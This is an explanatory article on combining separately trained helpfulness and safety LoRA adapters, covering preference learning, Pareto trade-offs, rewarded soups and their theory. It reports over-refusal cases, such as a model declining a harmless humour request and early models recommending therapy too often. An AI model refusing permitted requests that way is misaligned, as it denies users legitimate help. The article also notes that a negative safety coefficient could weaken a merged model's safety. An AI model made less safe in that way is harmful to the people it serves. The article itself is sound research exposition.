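# Combining separately trained helpfulness and safety adapters in language models

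## Two objectives, two adapters: the background

Developers who turn a language model into an assistant usually want it to do what users ask and to avoid causing harm. Researchers call these objectives helpfulness and harmlessness (or safety). Developers commonly train one model on both at once, but they can also train two small add-ons to the same model, one for each objective, and combine them afterwards. These add-ons are LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA, a technique from 2021, changes a large model's behaviour by training a small number of extra weights. A developer who has both adapters can adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety at any time without training again.

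### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

An assistant can refuse too much or too little. *MidPO* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each, from two 7-billion-parameter models that were both trained on helpfulness and safety together. A user asks how to make their wife "explode with laughter", and one model replies that it can't help because people respond to humour differently. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Another user asks how to capture wild animals for illegal trade, and the other model lists snares, traps, guns and poisons. Qi and colleagues picked these cases to motivate a rival method, so they don't show how common either failure is.

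Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic measured the conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers built two datasets. For one, they asked a model for help and picked the better of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then trained models to predict these choices. A model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, which means that the two sets of labels often favour opposite replies.

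Refusal makes the problem worse because it is easy to learn. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score on a provocative prompt, while a helpful answer takes skill. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training. They also found that larger preference models, up to 52 billion parameters, performed better on both datasets and were less sensitive to the exact mix. Much of the work on combining adapters uses models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, where the conflict may be sharper than in larger ones.

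### LoRA adapters

A language model holds what it has learned in large matrices of numbers, its weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original matrix frozen and learned only a change to it, which they wrote as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the frozen d × k matrix. B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W₀. The developer sets the rank r far below d and k. The constant α scales the change, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when r changes. A and B are the adapter's factors, and (α/r)BA is its update.

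Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other factor. With A random, B changes at the first step, and A changes once B is no longer zero.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A and B have 4096 × 8 = 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, report that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 takes about 60 gigabytes of memory in full and about 23 with LoRA. LoRA reduces storage even more. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues put a hundred adapted versions at about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes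 for a hundred full copies. However, Mao and colleagues report that LoRA still lags behind full fine-tuning in areas such as mathematics and code, so a result from fully fine-tuned models may not hold for adapters.

Once training ends, a developer can add the update to W₀ and run the model at its original speed, or subtract the update again and add a different one. A developer can also add two updates at once, each multiplied by its own merging coefficient, λ. Whether the resulting model is both helpful and safe has to be tested, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights.

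### Three ways to learn from preferences

A reward model is a network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared: y⁺ is the answer they preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the usual starting point is a fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. It equals σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimises

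L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over the dataset. Since only differences count, the absolute level of a score means nothing, and two reward models need not share a scale. Researchers who want to weigh one against the other have to normalise them.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses such scores. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the fixed reference model it started from, the objective is

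maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Reward models become less reliable as scores rise. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained language models against one and checked them with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the scores from the one used in training too high. The same problem can affect evaluations that use a reward model to score the finished system, as much of the research on combined adapters does.

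Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began from the known solution of the penalised problem above, πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[πᵣ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model alone:

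L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ) ]

Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the largest updates come from pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

### Preference data with separate labels

All three methods learn from the preferences annotators express when comparing answers. If annotators give one overall label per pair, that label includes a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, which differs from annotator to annotator. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Panacea* that two people can agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer but still give opposite overall labels, because they weigh the criteria differently.

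In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating each criterion independently. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and is ranked higher for harmlessness. The other gives a complete, well-organized response to the request, and is ranked higher for helpfulness. Because both answers in a pair can be unsafe, the crowdworkers also labelled each one as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate "cost model" on the safety data. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe.

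The same group at Peking University later released a larger dataset of this kind, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). It contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and 166,800 comparisons. Models from the Llama family generated the answers. Some comparisons have separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others have a single overall verdict. To test whether separate rankings help, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a model based on Llama 2 7B with each kind and compared the results with the model before fine-tuning. The model trained on single verdicts won 84.3% of comparisons on helpfulness and 88.6% on harmlessness, while the one trained on separate rankings won 87.4% and 94.0%. For an older model, the gain in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. The training algorithms also differed, with ordinary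 reinforcement learning for single verdicts and Safe RLHF for separate rankings, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

Those runs trained one model on both signals. Separate labels also let a developer train two adapters, one for helpfulness on the helpfulness rankings and one for safety on the harmlessness rankings. Qi and colleagues did this with PKU-SafeRLHF and a variant of DPO, and for the safety adapter they kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. On a question like the one about the serial killer, the two adapters learn to prefer opposite answers from the same pair. This conflict is intended, and reconciling the two preferences is left entirely to the step that combines the adapters.

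### Measuring a trade-off

To say how much each objective should count, researchers use preference weights μ, which sum to 1. The simplest use is a weighted sum of rewards:

r(x, y) = μ₁r₁(x, y) + μ₂r₂(x, y)

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) shows how the weights on helpfulness and safety affect which of three answers to a question about hacking a computer network scores highest. Operational advice scored 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. A constructive refusal, which pointed to legitimate security resources, scored 0.65 and 0.74, and a bare refusal scored 0.30 and 0.79. At equal weights, the constructive refusal scores highest, with about 0.70 against about 0.55 for each of the others. With all the weight on safety, the bare refusal scores highest, although it is only 0.05 points safer than the constructive refusal and 0.35 points less helpful.

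Training a model with PPO on the weighted sum is called MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback), and it is the usual form of joint training in comparisons with combined adapters. Safe RLHF is also joint training, but it maximises helpfulness under a limit on expected cost and adjusts the weight on safety during training. MORLHF needs a separate run for every choice of μ. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) note in *Rewarded soups* that small changes in preference can change the best solution a lot, so a developer who wants to serve many preferences needs a fine grid of preference weights and far more runs than there are objectives. Their method averages the parameters of models trained on different rewards and needs only one run per reward.

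Each of these methods offers a range of trade-offs, so comparing them means comparing sets of models. Suppose four models have the following scores, where higher is better for helpfulness and safety. The last two columns use equal preference weights.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Linear utility (higher is better) | Tchebyshev utility (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
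| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D. No model dominates A, B or C, so these three make up the Pareto front. Any model that is better than one of them on one objective is worse on another.

Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that the set dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), model A covers a rectangle of 0.9 by 0.2, B one of 0.5 by 0.5 and C one of 0.2 by 0.9. Together, with overlaps counted once, they cover 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41. D adds no area, and removing B would reduce the total to 0.32.

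*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) stresses that the choice of reference point matters a great deal. If the point moves to (0.3, 0.3), A and C fall outside the region and count for zero, leaving only B, with an area of 0.04. Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. Higher is better in the version above, which Kong and colleagues use with a reference point of −0.1 on each objective. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. With (0.9, 0.9) as the ideal point, the three models would score 0.40, and A and C alone would score 0.49, which is worse.

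Hypervolume judges the whole front. A user with particular weights μ cares about the one model they will get, and for that Kong and colleagues use two utilities. Linear utility is the weighted sum again, applied to a model's average scores: μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂. Tchebyshev utility looks at the worst case. It takes the best attainable score on each objective, z₁ and z₂, and reports the largest weighted shortfall:

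max( μ₁|r₁ − z₁|, μ₂|r₂ − z₂| )

Lower values are better. Zhong and colleagues reverse the sign of this measure, so higher values are better in their version, but the ranking of models is the same.

The two utilities can rank models differently. The straight line from A to C passes through (0.55, 0.55), just above B, so whatever the weights, A or C has a higher linear utility than B, and training on a weighted sum would give no reason to produce B. On Tchebyshev utility with equal weights and best scores of 0.9, B wins because it is never more than 0.4 short of the best on either objective, while A and C each fall 0.7 short on one. Missing a model like B does no harm if users trade the objectives at a fixed rate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that for linear utilities only the convex hull matters, meaning the solutions that are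 best under some set of weights. For safety a fixed rate seems doubtful, since few people would accept a model that is very helpful but often dangerous just because its average score is good.

Training two adapters takes two runs, whereas Kong and colleagues trained 11 MORLHF models to cover one pair of objectives. Combining adapters therefore takes less training, but the combination can only draw on what its adapters have already learned. Kong and colleagues used a router, a small network that sets each adapter's share from the input, to mix LoRA adapters on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In reward-model scores, the mixture matched MORLHF on a task that set helpfulness against safety, but fell short on an assistant task that added humour as a third objective. Do combined adapters give better trade-offs than one jointly trained model, and what are their drawbacks?

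## Rewarded soups: averaging the weights of models trained on different rewards

The simplest way to combine two trained models is to average their corresponding weights. By 2022, researchers had found that the averaged model often performs well if the original models started from the same pretrained network. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of a model on one task with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and averaged them instead of keeping only the best copy. This often improved accuracy and robustness, and the averaged model needed no more compute to run than a single copy.

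Rame and colleagues borrowed the idea and the name from *Model soups* in 2023, but trained each copy on a different reward. They wanted a range of models with different trade-offs rather than the single better model that *Model soups* had aimed for. One reason they give in their slides is that no single reward suits everyone, since people who label answers agree with each other only about 65% of the time.

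### The recipe

A rewarded soup takes five steps:

1. Take one pretrained model and fine-tune it to follow instructions. Every later run starts from this model.
2. Run reinforcement learning once for each reward, and change nothing else between runs. With N rewards, this gives N sets of weights, θ₁ to θ_N.
3. Average the weights: θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N. The merging coefficients λ are zero or positive and sum to 1.
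4. Try many sets of coefficients on validation prompts, which played no part in training. Score the answers by what the user wants and keep the best set.
5. Run the resulting network like any other model.

For adapters, the average has a simple form. Each run starts from the same weights θ₀ and adds its own update, so θᵢ = θ₀ + Δᵢ. Because the coefficients sum to 1, the average is θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + … + λ_NΔ_N, the starting model plus a weighted sum of the updates. Suppose one weight is 0.50 at the start, a helpfulness run raises it to 0.58 and a safety run lowers it to 0.46. With coefficients of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety, the soup's value is 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.08 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.55. (Averaging the LoRA factors B and A separately gives a different result, as a later section explains.)

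The example also shows a drawback of the method. Neither update is applied at full strength, and increasing the safety update's share reduces the helpfulness update's share.

Step 4 needs no training, only answers to some prompts and a way to score them. With two rewards, Rame and colleagues tried 11 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If a user's preference weights μ are known, the developer can skip the search and set λ equal to μ. In a test on image captioning, both approaches came close to the best possible choice.

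### Mixing rewards or mixing weights

MORLHF mixes the rewards before training, so engineers must choose the trade-off before they have seen any model's answers. A soup mixes the weights after training, which lets engineers look at the answers first. If users later change their minds, engineers only have to change λ.

The gap in training runs between MORLHF and a soup grows quickly with the number of rewards. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. MORLHF needs a run for each of these divisions, while a soup needs one run per reward. Another reward can be added to a soup without retraining the existing models. The runs are also independent, so separate organisations could each train a model on private data and share only the weights.

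These savings exist only for a developer who wants to offer several trade-offs or hasn't yet chosen one. A developer who knows from the start how much helpfulness and safety should each count needs only one training run with MORLHF, compared with two for a soup.

### The language experiments

Rame and colleagues tested the method on five language tasks. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, then trained LoRA adapters with PPO. They used only reward models that other developers had already published.

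| Task | Rewards | MORLHF runs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness and faithfulness to the article | A full range of preference weights |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness and faithfulness to the post | A full range of preference weights |
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Two general models of answer quality | Equal weights only |
| Movie reviews | Two general models of answer quality | Equal weights only |
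| Assistant | Two general models of answer quality, then four | Equal weights only, for the two-reward test |

They first checked for linear mode connectivity, which means that a soup scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the scores of the models it combines. For example, if one model scores 1.0 on completeness and the other 2.0, an equal mix should score at least 1.5. The soups met this condition on the language tasks. As λ moved from 0 to 1, their scores traced a curve above the straight line between the two trained models' scores.

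The second check compared the soup with MORLHF. The soup's curve passed through the point MORLHF reached with equal weights. For the two summary tasks, the researchers also compared whole fronts by hypervolume, where lower is better in their version. On news summaries, MORLHF did better by about 7%, scoring 0.340 to the soup's 0.367. On Reddit summaries, the soup did better by less than 1%, scoring 1.176 to MORLHF's 1.186. The researchers repeated some captioning runs with new random seeds but report no repeats for language, so the smaller gap could easily be noise. The results support only the claim that the two methods perform about equally well on summaries.

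Sample summaries show how changing λ affects the text. One news article was about mobs in Malawi that attacked people they suspected of being vampires. The model trained for completeness mentioned the killings, the suspicion of vampirism and the no-go zones that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared. The model trained for faithfulness wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death", which leaves less room for error. The mixtures mostly lost detail as the share of the faithfulness model grew, though not smoothly. Those with a faithfulness share between 0.2 and 0.4 said the mobs had killed nine people, a figure that neither of the original models gave.

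All the sample summaries were grammatical. To check for damage that the two rewards might not detect, Rame and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a separate language model predicts a text. The soups' perplexity lay between that of the two original models, so averaging didn't make the text less natural. The researchers also doubled the length of training for news summaries, in case longer runs pushed the two models too far apart to average, and the soups still performed well.

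In all of these runs, the models wrote only 16 to 32 tokens at a time during training, or roughly one or two dozen English words. That is enough for a one-sentence summary, but much too short for a full answer to a technical question or for the careful partial help that a good assistant gives on a sensitive request.

### How many joint runs two soup runs replace

Rame and colleagues measured the saving in training by imagining a population of users whose preference weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user receives the available model that scores best on their weighted sum of the two rewards. The soup always provides 11 mixtures made from two training runs. MORLHF provides M models, each from its own run, and the researchers varied M.

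On news summaries, Reddit summaries and image captioning, MORLHF matched the soup only when M was much larger than 2. The researchers don't say exactly how large M had to be.

The choice of MORLHF models probably makes the soup look somewhat better than it should. For each number of runs M, "Rewarded soups" averages over every possible selection of M from the 11 preference weights, including poor ones such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A developer limited to three runs would space them out, for example at 0, 0.5 and 1, and would serve more users well. Against well-spaced runs, the soup's advantage may be modest with two rewards, but it should remain with many rewards, because covering the range of preferences then takes many runs.

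### An assistant without a safety reward

The rewards in the assistant task did not separate helpfulness from safety, although the task looks like the most relevant one for combining them. Its prompts came from helpfulness and harmlessness data collected by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, and Rame and colleagues describe the goal as giving helpful and harmless answers to sensitive questions. But all four reward models, which came from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant, scored answers on whether they were good responses to the question. The models differed only in architecture and training. Three used versions of a network called DeBERTa, and one used ELECTRA.

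In the first test, the researchers trained two adapters, each on a different one of these reward models, and varied λ. In the second, they trained four adapters and gave each a coefficient of ¼. The soup balanced the four scores, which shows that the method works with more than two rewards. But this is little evidence of how well it would balance helpfulness against safety, because reward models that all score general quality will usually rank answers the same way, so their rewards seldom conflict.

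### Rewards that conflict

How much a soup loses when rewards conflict is therefore a question for the experiments outside language. None of these used LoRA adapters.

Image captioning offers the clearest comparison because some of its standard scores are more alike than others. BLEU rewards words or phrases that also appear in human-written captions, ROUGE rewards covering more of what those captions contain, and METEOR also accepts synonyms. Rame and colleagues trained a captioning network on one score at a time and compared the soups with joint training. The soup was clearly better when they paired ROUGE with the version of BLEU most similar to it. With a less similar version of BLEU, both methods had a hypervolume of 0.140. Joint training was better when they paired BLEU with METEOR, the score least like the others.

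The same pattern appeared in image generation. The researchers fine-tuned about 10% of the weights of a 2.2-billion-parameter image model, first on two rewards for visual appeal. The soup gave a better front than joint training. When they added a reward for images that a detector considered safe, joint training scored higher than the soup. They suspect that the safety reward was too different from the other two, because the detector was less likely to flag worse images as unsafe, so safety conflicted with quality. Evasive answers pose a similar problem in language models.

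Two further experiments support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In the first, a simulated humanoid learned to run either as fast as possible or with a penalty for forceful movements. Joint training with the two rewards weighted equally slightly outperformed the soup. In the second, models learned to locate small, medium or large objects in pictures, and training on small objects made a model worse at large ones. An equal average of all three models did about as well as the model they had started from, so the gains from specialising had largely cancelled out. Joint training did no better than the average.

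Rame and colleagues accept that soups are likely to do less well when rewards are fully opposed. Their intuition is that opposed rewards drive the weights further apart, so linear mode connectivity may fail. For such cases they propose combining the two methods. A developer would first train one model on all the rewards together, then use it as the starting point for a separate run on each reward, and average the resulting models. They did not test this, but they tried something similar in captioning, where adding a jointly trained model to the soup, between the two specialised ones, improved its front. That improvement shows that the original soup had not reached the best trade-offs available.

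The paper's most important finding for combining a helpfulness adapter with a safety adapter is that weight averaging works best when the rewards are similar. Similar rewards also leave less of a trade-off to manage.

### Averaging outputs instead of weights

Another way to combine two models is to run both and average their predictions. In the captioning experiments, this scored better than averaging the weights. Rame and colleagues did not consider the comparison fair, because running two models doubles the computation needed for every answer.

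In a later talk, *Diverse and Efficient Ensembling of Deep Networks*, Ramé (2024) compared averaging models' weights with averaging their outputs. Averaging weights takes one pass through the network per prediction, instead of one pass per model, but it requires a shared architecture and linear mode connectivity, whereas averaging outputs works for any set of models. Ramé also argued that weight averaging gets easier as models get larger. If so, results from a 7-billion-parameter model may understate how well soups work at larger sizes.

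A second LoRA adapter takes up little memory, so running it mostly adds computing time. A developer might accept the extra time for a system where safety matters more than speed. The captioning result doesn't show how large the benefit would be for a language model.

### Limits of the method

A soup's quality depends on the rewards used to train its models. Ramé and colleagues hoped that averaging would reduce the effect of one badly designed reward, but they did not claim it would solve the problem. The scores in their language experiments may also be too high, as in the tests by Bai and colleagues, because the same reward models were used for training and evaluation. In a later method called WARM, Ramé and others train several reward models, average their weights and use the resulting model to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

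A second limit concerns users whose preferences are not a weighted sum of the rewards, such as someone who wants the most helpful model above some minimum level of safety. Rame and colleagues offer theoretical support only for users who would trade one reward for another at a fixed rate. For other users, a developer can still use step 4 of the recipe to rank the mixtures by any computable rule, including one with a minimum, but there is no assurance that the mixtures include a good model for them. Captioning experiments provide some encouraging evidence. The researchers scored the soups on measures that no weighted sum of the two training rewards could reproduce, and mixtures often did better than either of the two models being averaged.

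Letting users choose their own coefficients also has risks. A model that adapts to each person's preferences may reinforce their biases and narrow the information they see, and the researchers suggested keeping personalisation within bounds set by carefully inspected rewards. Those bounds would also have to cover the coefficients. In captioning, a negative coefficient lowered the reward that an ingredient had been trained to raise, so a user could try to make a model less safe by setting a negative coefficient on its safety adapter.

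The method depends on linear mode connectivity, which Rame and colleagues treated as a working hypothesis. It held in every setting they tried, but they could prove that soups come close to the best trade-offs only under simplified assumptions about how rewards depend on the weights.

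## When a weighted average of weights reaches the best trade-offs

A weighted average of adapters can score better than we would expect from the individual adapters' scores and still be far from the best available trade-off. How close it gets depends on how steeply each reward falls in different directions as the model's weights move away from the best values for that reward. If the rewards have a simple mathematical form, we can calculate the best trade-off exactly and compare the weighted average with it.

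### Two hypotheses

Rame and colleagues based rewarded soups on two working hypotheses. One is linear mode connectivity. In symbols, for every reward Rₖ and every choice of merging coefficients,

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λ_NRₖ(θ_N)

The other is Pareto optimality, meaning that every trade-off on the Pareto front can be achieved by some mixture of the trained models. If that is true, then for any preference weights μ, some mixture is the best possible model, because the highest weighted sum of rewards always occurs on the front. But the mixture with λ = μ need not be the best one.

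Researchers can test connectivity directly, but nobody knows a language model's true Pareto front, so Rame and colleagues compared their soups with MORLHF instead. A soup that matches MORLHF could still fall short of what better training would achieve.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in different orders, so averaging their weights blends unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network keep the same order, and their weights usually stay close together.

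The distance between the two models' weights matters because a small change in the weights changes a network's output roughly in proportion. When the models are close, averaging their weights therefore gives almost the same output as running both and averaging their outputs. Rame and colleagues show that the error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between the models, so halving the distance reduces the error to about a quarter.

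*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the idea of a shared start. It describes pretraining as creating a "basic capability basin", a region of weights within which models perform almost identically and outside which they quickly lose all their abilities. Averaging fine-tuned models that stay inside this basin should preserve their abilities. The safety basin, the region within which a model stays safe, was as large as the basic one in Llama and Qwen models but much smaller in Mistral, so an update that leaves a Mistral model fluent could still make it unsafe.

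Later experiments mostly confirm connectivity. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to one trained with evolution strategies, which search by making random changes to the weights. It found no significant drop in accuracy along the line between the two models' weights. However, both models had learned the same tasks, so their training objectives didn't conflict.

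*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) mixed LoRA updates from different training methods and measured how well the merged model predicted the answers to school maths problems. Some pairs mixed smoothly, but there was a sharp barrier between DPO and RIFT past the halfway point. The test may exaggerate the problem, because it scores the answer straight after the question, and the DPO model had learned to write out long workings first. The result is still a reason to train a helpfulness adapter and a safety adapter with the same algorithm.

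There is less evidence on Pareto optimality. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several code-writing models, each with a checking program of different strictness. Mixing two of the models reproduced the trade-off across the whole family. As the mixture changed, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat, while failures shifted from programs that used too much time or memory to programs that gave wrong answers. But the stricter checks built on the looser ones, so the rewards conflicted much less than helpfulness and safety do.

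### The quadratic case

Near its highest point, a smooth reward looks like an upside-down bowl. Setting the score at the top to zero, we can write it as

Rᵢ(θ) = −½(θ − θᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(θ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the set of weights that maximises reward i, and training on that reward alone is assumed to find it. The curvature matrix Hᵢ describes how steeply the reward falls in each direction away from θᵢ.

For preference weights μ, the best model maximises μ₁R₁ + … + μ_NR_N. At that point the gradient is zero:

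μ₁H₁(θ − θ₁) + … + μ_NH_N(θ − θ_N) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ* = (Σ μᵢHᵢ)⁻¹ Σ μᵢHᵢθᵢ

The best model is therefore a weighted average of the single-reward models, with matrices as the weights. Each reward counts for more in the directions where it falls more steeply. A soup uses one number per model, so it gives each model the same weight in every direction.

A single number is enough if the curvature matrices are proportional, so that Hᵢ = cᵢH for some shared matrix H. Then H cancels and the best merging coefficients are

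λᵢ = μᵢcᵢ / Σ μⱼcⱼ

These coefficients are never negative and sum to 1, so for every μ, some weighted average of the trained weights gives the best model. With two rewards, the best models lie on the line segment between θ₁ and θ₂. If the matrices are equal, setting λ = μ gives the best model.

If the curvatures are proportional but not equal, setting λ = μ picks the wrong point on the line. For example, if helpfulness has four times the curvature of safety, a user who weights the two equally should get coefficients of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Multiplying all the helpfulness scores by four would have the same effect, which is one more reason to normalise the rewards.

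Mathematicians have proved the same result for general optimisation problems. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) shows that the best solutions form a line segment when two quadratic objectives have proportional curvature, and *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) extends this to any number of objectives. *Simpliciality of strongly convex problems* (Hamada and Ichiki, 2019) covers a broader class of objectives with a single peak each, and shows that the set of best solutions has the same basic shape but may be bent. For helpfulness, safety and humour, it would be a bent triangle. The three single-reward models are its corners, and each edge contains the best trade-offs between two of the rewards. A soup, by contrast, covers the flat triangle with the same corners.

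### A soup that is connected but far from the front

Take a model with only two weights. Helpfulness is highest at θ₁ = (0, 0) and safety at θ₂ = (1, 1). Their curvature matrices are

H₁ = diag(1, 10) and H₂ = diag(10, 1)

so helpfulness depends mostly on the second weight and safety mostly on the first. At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), helpfulness is −½(1 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.25) = −1.375, and by symmetry safety is the same.

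The helpfulness model scores 0 on helpfulness, and the safety model scores −½(1 + 10) = −5.5. Their average is −2.75, so the midpoint easily passes the connectivity test. Every soup passes when the rewards are shaped like upside-down bowls, because such a surface never dips below the straight line between two of its points.

For equal preference weights, the formula gives (10/11, 1/11) as the best model, which scores about −0.455 on both rewards. The midpoint falls three times as far short of each reward's maximum. Changing λ doesn't help, because the midpoint is already the best mixture on the line for these preferences.

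The two rewards in this example hardly conflict. A model can nearly satisfy both if its first weight is close to the best value for safety and its second is close to the best value for helpfulness. Averaging misses that model because it gives both weights intermediate values. A soup's poor result therefore doesn't prove that helpfulness and safety are hard to reconcile.

### How large the error can be

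Rame and colleagues derived a limit on this error for two quadratic rewards whose curvature matrices are diagonal, as in the example. Each weight then has its own ideal merging coefficient. In the example, the ideal share of the safety model is 10/11 for the first weight and 1/11 for the second. A soup must use one coefficient for both, so its error depends on how far apart the ideal coefficients are.

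Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any one weight. Let Δ be the amount each reward falls between its own best model and the other's, assumed to be the same for both. If the user weights the rewards equally, their bound simplifies to

error ≤ (Δ/4) × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

In the example, M is 10 and Δ is 5.5, which gives a limit of 0.920. The actual error is also 0.920 (1.375 − 0.455), so the example is the worst possible case for those values.

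If M is 1, the error is zero however far apart the two models are. At M = 2 it is at most 3% of Δ, at M = 10 at most 17%, and it never exceeds 25% for any M. In the quadratic case, a soup fails because the rewards depend on different weights, and that error grows with the distance between the models. Rame and colleagues suggest that curvatures differ more when rewards are more diverse, which would fit their finding that soups did worse on dissimilar rewards.

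The bound guarantees little for a real language model. M is a maximum over billions of weights, so one weight with an extreme ratio raises the bound to nearly 25% of Δ, even if the two adapters hardly differ on that weight. The quadratic form may also be wrong at larger distances. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* found flat basins with steep edges when testing the text that models generate, but a smooth landscape when testing the probabilities they assign to fixed answers.

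One remedy is to give each weight its own coefficient, based on an estimate of its curvature. *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning* (2024) found that this more flexible merging can bring the result closer to joint training, but it requires computing curvatures. The paper proposes using merged models as previews that take little compute, so developers can choose the weighting for a joint training run. Another remedy is to let the coefficients depend on the input, as routers do.

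### Merging during training

In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) train one model per reward for m steps, average their weights, restart every model from the average, and repeat. If m is the full length of training, this is a rewarded soup. If m is 1, it is joint training, because averaging two single steps from the same point gives the same result as one step on the averaged reward.

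For bowl-shaped objectives, they derived an upper bound on how far the final model can be from the best one. One part of the bound grows with (m − 1)², so that part is zero for joint training (m = 1) and largest for a soup. For a soup, the whole bound also grows with longer training. Longer training wouldn't help in the two-weight example either, because both models are already optimal for their own rewards and all the error comes from averaging them.

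Ghari and colleagues expect a moderate m to work best in practice, and they report that it gave better results than both extremes on molecule design, DNA sequences and text summaries. However, their method needs the preference weights before training starts, so a developer can't change the balance later.

### Bone Soups: mixing the rewards first

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, keep the balance adjustable and change what the ingredients learn. Each ingredient trains on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant. For two rewards, a number β between 0.5 and 1 sets the mixtures:

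h₁ = βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂

h₂ = (1 − β)r₁ + βr₂

In the quadratic case, both models being averaged are then on the true front and closer together than the single-reward models, so the straight line between them stays close to the front.

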